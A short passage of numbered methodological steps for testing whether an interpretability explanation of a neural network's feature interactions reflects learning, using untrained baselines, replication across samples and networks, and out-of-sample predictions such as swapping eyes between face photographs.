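4. Apply the whole procedure to untrained copies of the network. If their interactions are equally sparse and recur as often, these properties are not evidence of learning.
5. Look for the same interactions, with the same signs, in other samples of the class and in a separately trained network. Compare the agreement with chance for sets of that size.
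6. Use the explanation to predict something that didn't go into it, such as the effect of replacing both eyes in a photograph with those from another face. Compare the prediction with the network's actual output.
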